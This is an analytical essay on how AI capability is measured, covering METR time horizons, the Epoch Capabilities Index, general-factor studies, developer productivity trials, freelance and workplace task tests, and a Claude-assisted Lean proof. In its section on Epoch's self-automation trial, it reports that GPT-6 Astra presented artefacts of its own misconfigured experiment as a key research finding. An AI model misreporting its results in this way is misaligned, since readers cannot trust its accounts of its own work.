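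For newer models, METR has had to use other evidence. In September it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based that judgement, published in November (METR, 2026), mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its time-horizon chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models were weaker at work that called for judgement. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they did poorly when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations. In METR's own account of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that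 the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and have become more difficult to measure.

### The main criticisms

The most damaging criticism of the 2026 estimates is that they depend on very few long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and no task was longer than 30 hours. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few RE-Bench tasks. The original figure may be fair, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at that kind of problem, but a handful of tasks should not be able to change an estimate by nearly five hours.

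In the same analysis, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's results. The fitted curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing very short tasks, so a few silly failures make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Giving all models the same slope avoids much of this distortion. That version also best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks, and it put Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours.

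In response to doubts about its statistics, METR says that reasonable alternatives mostly lower the recent 50% horizons but keep them inside the published intervals. This is true, but it offers limited reassurance when an interval runs from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that experts' estimates are a little less accurate. The longest task times are therefore likely to be too high, just as the top score among 27 equally good chatbots is likely to overstate that chatbot's ability. METR also acknowledges that its contractors probably take longer than professionals would in their own jobs, because they don't know the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

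The horizons depend on the choice of baseline. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different benchmark, notes that METR let people use AI assistance on the RE-Bench tasks. This would make people faster and models' horizons shorter. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. Horizons rose by 28–47% when ErnestScribbler (2026) took those attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

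Then there is the kind of work in the tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the workforce. METR explicitly rejects the inference from an eight-hour horizon to the automation of jobs, since its tasks are mostly software and have clear criteria for success. Its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects the range across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. (METR has studied usefulness more directly in trials with working developers.)

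Extrapolation makes all these weaknesses worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extended versions of METR's trend with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure Naam derives for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

The size of the gap depends on the method. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. METR had not measured these horizons, so the comparison relies on converting scores from a composite index. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible as stated. If more than a fifth are, even a perfect agent can't reach 80%. These problems make the exact ratios unreliable, but they are unlikely to account for all of a thirtyfold gap,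 and METR's own findings on messy work also suggest a gap.

Forecasts based on the long-run trend have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above what the trend since 2019 implied. Less than two months later, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR defends its exponential curve as a much better fit to the data from 2019 to March 2025 than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it sees no sign of a slowdown. This is a good reason to describe past progress with an exponential curve, but a weaker reason to extend the curve into the future.

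### What survives a change of metric

Any metric that rises with ability will put models in the right order, apart from noise. Claims about the size or speed of progress also need a scale on which equal gains mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. Without one, "progress is accelerating" and "progress is hitting a wall" can both be true of the same models, depending on the scale used.

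Human completion time comes closer than most measures to an even scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, without assuming that every doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that this is roughly true for most lengths, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of that range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so some of the apparent speed of progress between them probably comes from measuring in human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question how to interpret a given jump.

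The growth is much too large for measurement error to explain. Horizons grew more than a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 7 hours for Opus 4.6, using the lowest of METR's main estimates for Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. Comparisons between neighbouring models are less certain. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap heavily, although the overlap overstates the doubt because both models attempted the same tasks.

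The doubling time is steadier than the horizons. If all the human times are twice what they should be, every horizon doubles and the growth rate doesn't change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation. The reanalysis did not vary the choice of tasks or the starting date, which can change doubling times much more, as the figures of 196 and 89 days show.

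An error that grows with task length would also change the rate. Suppose the recorded time for a task is proportional to its true length raised to the power 1.2, so that the longest tasks have the most exaggerated times. A true doubling time of 120 days would then appear as 100 days. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

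## Can one number stand for general ability?

Many people who share METR's chart would like one number for general ability, meaning how well a system does all kinds of intellectual work, including kinds nobody has tested. Well before ChatGPT, researchers disagreed about whether a test could provide such a number.

### The museum argument

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no benchmark can represent an ability as general as "language understanding", because any benchmark is a finite set of data put together by particular people in one time and place, and a general ability has no such limits. They compare benchmarks that claim this breadth to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.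 They argue that adding more tasks to a benchmark won't help, just as adding rooms won't complete the museum.

Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks from 2018. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and cut them to eight or nine, mainly for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. This procedure did not ensure that the tasks covered what linguists mean by understanding. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Companies still made sweeping claims. In January 2021, Microsoft called its model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI".

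Taken literally, the argument from finiteness is too strong, because a finite sample can support a general conclusion. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is finite and belongs to one time and place, but it can still give a good estimate of how millions will vote, because pollsters know who the voters are and choose among them more or less at random. GLUE's makers had no list of all the tasks that involve language, and they didn't choose at random from the ones they had. The argument does work against claims that nobody has supported, such as Microsoft's.

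Raji and colleagues concede that GLUE can show whether a model's skill carries over from one GLUE task to another, and they call effective benchmarks critical to progress. They want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as systematic suites of test items, error analysis and ablation (removing parts of a system to see what each contributes).

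Researchers can also generalise from test results without a list of all tasks. If models that do better on the tested tasks also tend to do better on untested ones, even a haphazard collection of tasks can predict performance on others. Researchers now have a lot of evidence on whether models follow this pattern.

### Scores that rise together

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a general intelligence, *g*. The statistical pattern is called a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests.

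Language models show this pattern too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Correlations of this size let one number replace many. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the best single summary of the scores (the first principal component) captures a share

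(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

of the variation among models. For ten tests with a correlation of 0.7, that is 73%. For ten unrelated tests, it would be 10%.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

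In 2023, however, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that they had only 29 models and that their statistical fit fell below the usual standard. Comprehension also correlated with reasoning (0.51) and language modelling (0.43), so even in Burnell's results, models that were strong in comprehension tended to be strong in the other two.

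This is a serious reply to the museum argument. GLUE's tasks may be an arbitrary selection, but that matters less if nearly any selection ranks models in much the same order. A combined score can also predict better than its parts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a single capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

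### How Epoch turns many scores into one

A capability index gives each model one number, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. A simple average would be unfair, because models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method that Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind. It is similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

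score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For a single question, this formula would give the chance of success. Epoch applies it to the score on a whole benchmark, because item-by-item results are often unavailable.

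Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each have a slope of 0.1. Model Y scores 73% on Easy and 27% on Hard. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, Y's capability is about 1/0.1 = 10 points above Easy's difficulty and, by the same calculation, about 10 points below Hard's. Model X takes only Easy and model Z takes only Hard. Both score 50%, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. If X's capability is set at 130, Y's is about 140 and Z's is about 150.

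| Model | Easy (difficulty 130) | Hard (difficulty 150) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken (expected: 12%) | 130 |
| Y | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| Z | Not taken (expected: 88%) | 50% | 150 |

Z is therefore 20 points ahead of X, even though they never took the same test. Model Y links them, much as a shared opponent links two chatbots in the Arena. With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

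Slopes matter because the same gain in score can reflect a smaller improvement in capability on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3) the same difficulty, 145.4. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

### What a score of 174 means

Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, because Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a bigger gap than the 20 points between those two older models. The scale has no natural zero, so these scores don't mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

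Even comparing gaps depends on the choice of formula. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. In the example above, the gains from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% on Easy both count as 10 points only because the scale uses a logistic formula. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and give almost the same ranking, but change the sizes of the gaps and therefore the apparent speed of progress.

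Ho and colleagues looked for a change in that speed. They found that the best models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, on an earlier scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. This is just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they tried the same method on simulated data without any acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. A change in the tests could also make progress appear to accelerate. If test makers add many hard reasoning problems just as developers begin training models to reason, the index will shift towards what the new models do best.

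Published scores also change. Lee's early analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra's score as 166 points, and by November it was 169. Epoch estimates all the models' scores together, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model. In November, Epoch also adopted a Bayesian method, which estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. Stewart reports a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

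Some of what the index leaves out matters a great deal to users. In Lee's analysis, Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167, so a software company that chose by the overall number would have chosen the wrong model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the main remaining dimension after Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. The two models at the top of the index in November also failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

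The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the leaders. The choice of tests can also bias the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It also says that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

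### What the IQ dispute adds

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what an IQ score measures, and several of their arguments apply to AI.

The strength of a general factor depends on which models are tested. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a general level, with variance V, and an unrelated part specific to the test, with variance 1. The correlation between the tests is then V/(V + 1). In a sample that runs from primitive models to the latest ones, V might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among this year's best models, V might be only 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. But the gap between old and new models can't fully explain the general factor, because *One Capability or Many?* (2026)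 studied a snapshot of frontier models and still found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

The answer also depends on which tests are used. The five benchmarks that gave the figure of 90% cover mathematics, programming and academic questions, and none involves images, sound or remembering information over several days. Ilić and Gignac suspected that similar tests had inflated their own result, so they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). They expected true AGI to do well on both verbal and spatial tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between one-factor and three-factor studies partly to a lack of diversity in the tests, and adds that AI may need a different range of tests from people.

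A general factor doesn't have to be a cause, either. Spearman thought of *g* as something like mental energy, which some people have more of than others. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used artificial scores to show that the correlations could arise without it. If a mind has thousands of small, independent skills and each test draws on a random 70% of them, any two tests will share many skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.7. The first component of ten such tests would explain about 73% of the variance, as in the earlier calculation, even though the mind has no general ability.

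In language models, many separate skills may improve together simply because newer models are bigger and have more training data. In Burnell's 2023 study, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The factor can still be useful for prediction, but its predictions could fail if developers change how they train models, for example by focusing entirely on programming.

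In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *The New Republic* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow definition to start from until researchers learned more, though critics have quoted it as an admission that IQ is circular. The ECI is easy to defend if "general capability" just means a tendency to do well on benchmarks like Epoch's 41. But then a record ECI score can't show that AI is approaching human intelligence, which isn't defined by those benchmarks. In many public arguments about AI progress, people start with this narrow meaning but draw conclusions about general capability in the broad sense.

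Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li argue in *Making Intelligence* (2023) that more data would not settle what the broad meaning should include. IQ tests and AI benchmarks both set standards for performance on tasks considered relevant to intelligence, and choosing those tasks is partly a judgement about what is worth being good at. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that benchmark makers should state these judgements openly, since nobody can avoid making them. This seems right about the choice of tasks, but the correlations are still real once someone has chosen the tasks.

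### Choosing the target first

Instead of extracting a general factor from whatever benchmarks exist, researchers can first define general intelligence and then build tests for it. François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, took this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of

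difficulty of generalising/(prior knowledge + experience).

On one view of intelligence, a system that learns an unfamiliar game in 10 hours of practice is more intelligent than one that needs 10,000 hours to play it equally well. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence on this view, because a developer with enough training data can train a system to almost any level of skill.

This definition directly addresses the worry that models have just practised for the test, but it is very hard to apply in full. Outsiders don't know how much relevant experience a company's model got in training, and even insiders would struggle to quantify it. The ARC-AGI puzzles avoid this problem by using unfamiliar problems that require little background knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 also scores how efficiently a model plays, but practice on similar puzzles during training still doesn't count against the model. Chollet's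 full formula also weights each task by importance, and someone has to choose those weights.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This differs from economic definitions, such as the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. The paper adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities into broad areas based on a century of factor analysis. It scores AI systems in ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with full marks would count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their results by domain are still useful.

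| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the table also shows no progress in three of the ten domains, which an index based on mathematics, coding and science tests could easily miss. And a scale that ranks models well can't rank people alongside them. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Many adults would do worse in mathematics and better at storing memories, so whether GPT-5 ranks above or below them depends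 on which ability is tested.

How far GPT-5 still has to go depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. Its total would be 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted double, but 50% if the three memory domains did instead. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage and so have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each domain.

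Another framework based on the same theory of human abilities weights them very differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) assigns half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability because it treats the body as central to human cognition. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Factor analysis can show which human abilities tend to go together, but not how much the lack of a body should lower a generality score.

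Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary average of the n domain scores with a generalised mean,

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise unevenness more, and as p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root. Fourati's index averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

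The objection is reasonable, because skill at mathematics doesn't make up for a worker's inability to remember yesterday's instructions. But the 24% figure depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. For the GPT-5 scores in the table, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, and replacing it with 1% gives about 39%. No test is precise enough to tell those two levels of memory apart. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, where its versions got about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages from unrelated tests have no common unit.

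*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of ten faculties instead of a total score. AI systems would take the same tests, under the same conditions, as a large and representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The profile would show what percentage of those adults a system beats in each faculty. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each, and a high score in one faculty couldn't make up for a low score in another.

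The ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues differ from the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. The faculties include attention, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition, but not mathematics as a separate faculty. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because they care about what it can do, not how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think that using a search tool to make up for unreliable recall hides a weakness. The same product could therefore get a good memory score from one group and a poor one from the other.

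The proposal is still a plan, and its example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A profile also still needs weights, because each faculty requires an overall score. Someone has to decide, for example, how much remembering a story should count compared with remembering a list of words.

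## Do higher scores go with better work and real discoveries?

Most people who follow AI progress care less about how to weight a test than about whether models do more useful work than before, and researchers have looked for evidence of this outside benchmarks. Randomised trials are the best way to show what AI causes, but the best-known ones cover only programmers. Studies of paid projects and office work cover more ground but depend more on human judgement, and outsiders can hardly check a company's records of its own work. Mathematical discoveries and forecasts can't come from leaked answers, because nobody knew the answers when the models answered.

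### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who knew their projects well. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Developers choosing for themselves would probably have used AI where they expected it to help, which would have biased the comparison. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

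That trial ran from February to June 2025, and its tools are long out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and gathered data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published results in February that point towards a speedup, though both new intervals include zero.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
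| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

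A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two. Across all ten tasks, AI would save 16% of the time. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 5%.

Another problem was that one developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

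The developers' reluctance to give up AI shows that they value it. It is weaker evidence that AI makes them faster, since developers in the first trial felt faster when they were slower. An outside reanalysis suggests that developers' expectations somewhat predict the speedup. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save substantial time, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most.

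People report far larger gains in surveys. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that their work was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. METR's first trial, which covered that month, measured a slowdown. The two groups were different, and value isn't the same as speed, but the mismatch is a good reason to discount the survey's larger figures. METR staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

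### Code that passes the tests

A benchmark graded by a program can also overstate how useful the work is. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes hidden tests, but the people who maintain a software project also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written fixes.

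Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also showed them human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

The study shows that a score of 60% on the benchmark did not mean that maintainers could use 60% of the fixes as they stood. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that they were unable to write acceptable code.

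### Paid projects

OpenAI's 2025 test GDPval covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

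GPT-5.2 scored 68 points lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, matching the professional's work on only 2.5% of projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Both tests compare AI with professionals on real types of work, but GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, 3D models and audio, which a model has to produce with specialist software.

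Scores on the index are low but rising quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5). Less than eight months earlier, the best score was 2.5%. On 240 projects, the best result rose from six successes to 38, and sampling error alone gives the 15.8% score a range of about 11% to 20%. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

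Better models may not account for the whole rise. The new runs used stronger software, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and had a second agent criticise the first one's work until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. These choices are reasonable for testing what a model can do, but they make the comparison with older results less direct.

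The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human graders. It adjusted the judge until its average matched the human verdicts on older models, then used it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. One reason it accepted too many projects is that an AI judge has to operate the same professional software that the AI workers struggle with. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, and a judge that never opens the 3D model won't see how crude it is.

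The projects also do not fit METR's time-horizon approach, because models succeeded at least as often on projects that took people longer. Models still cannot do some work that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can complete in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, experiment design and short research reports. According to Stewart, each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

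The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the 65% may consist mostly of the easier requirements.

One of Astra's mistakes would have been serious in published research. In a pilot experiment, it set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the finished report might have believed it.

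In November, Epoch tested six recent models on research tasks, and none met its standard on any task. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The index doesn't measure everything Epoch's staff care about. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor at checking their own work.

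The trials are small. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead is then probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Epoch's choice of tasks also makes progress harder to see. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a trial removes the tasks models have mastered, they can keep failing everything that remains even while people hand over more and more of the work. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "Professional outputs that match industry standards", which could be true for some industries but not for Epoch's work.

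### What OpenAI's agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 18 November, the day after Epoch's report. It estimates that in October, agents working unaided on OpenAI's own research completed 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

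OpenAI needed these tasks done, so the figures avoid the main weakness of a benchmark. But OpenAI estimated the figures itself and has an interest in the result, and its researchers chose which tasks to hand over. The doubling overstates the improvement if they gave the agents easier tasks in October than in March, and understates it if they had come to trust the agents with harder ones. The second seems more likely when tools are getting better, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

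Heavy use also suggests that the researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some used as much as $23,000. But list prices overstate OpenAI's costs, and researchers who don't pay the bill may spend freely.

A success rate of 46% also looks low beside the time horizons in METR's tests. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 50% success there on tasks that take people about 12 hours. OpenAI's agents were newer but still failed more than half the time on much shorter tasks. As in the maintainers' study, models did worse on work that somebody needed than on a test of roughly the same skill.

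### Results with no answer key

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

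Most of the usual doubts about a high score don't apply to this proof. The model can't have memorised it, because nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, and it can't have got 17 million lines right by luck. Good presentation doesn't affect whether the proof passes the checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

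Alpöge, a leading mathematician, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). He was part of the system that succeeded, as the memory software was part of the system that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

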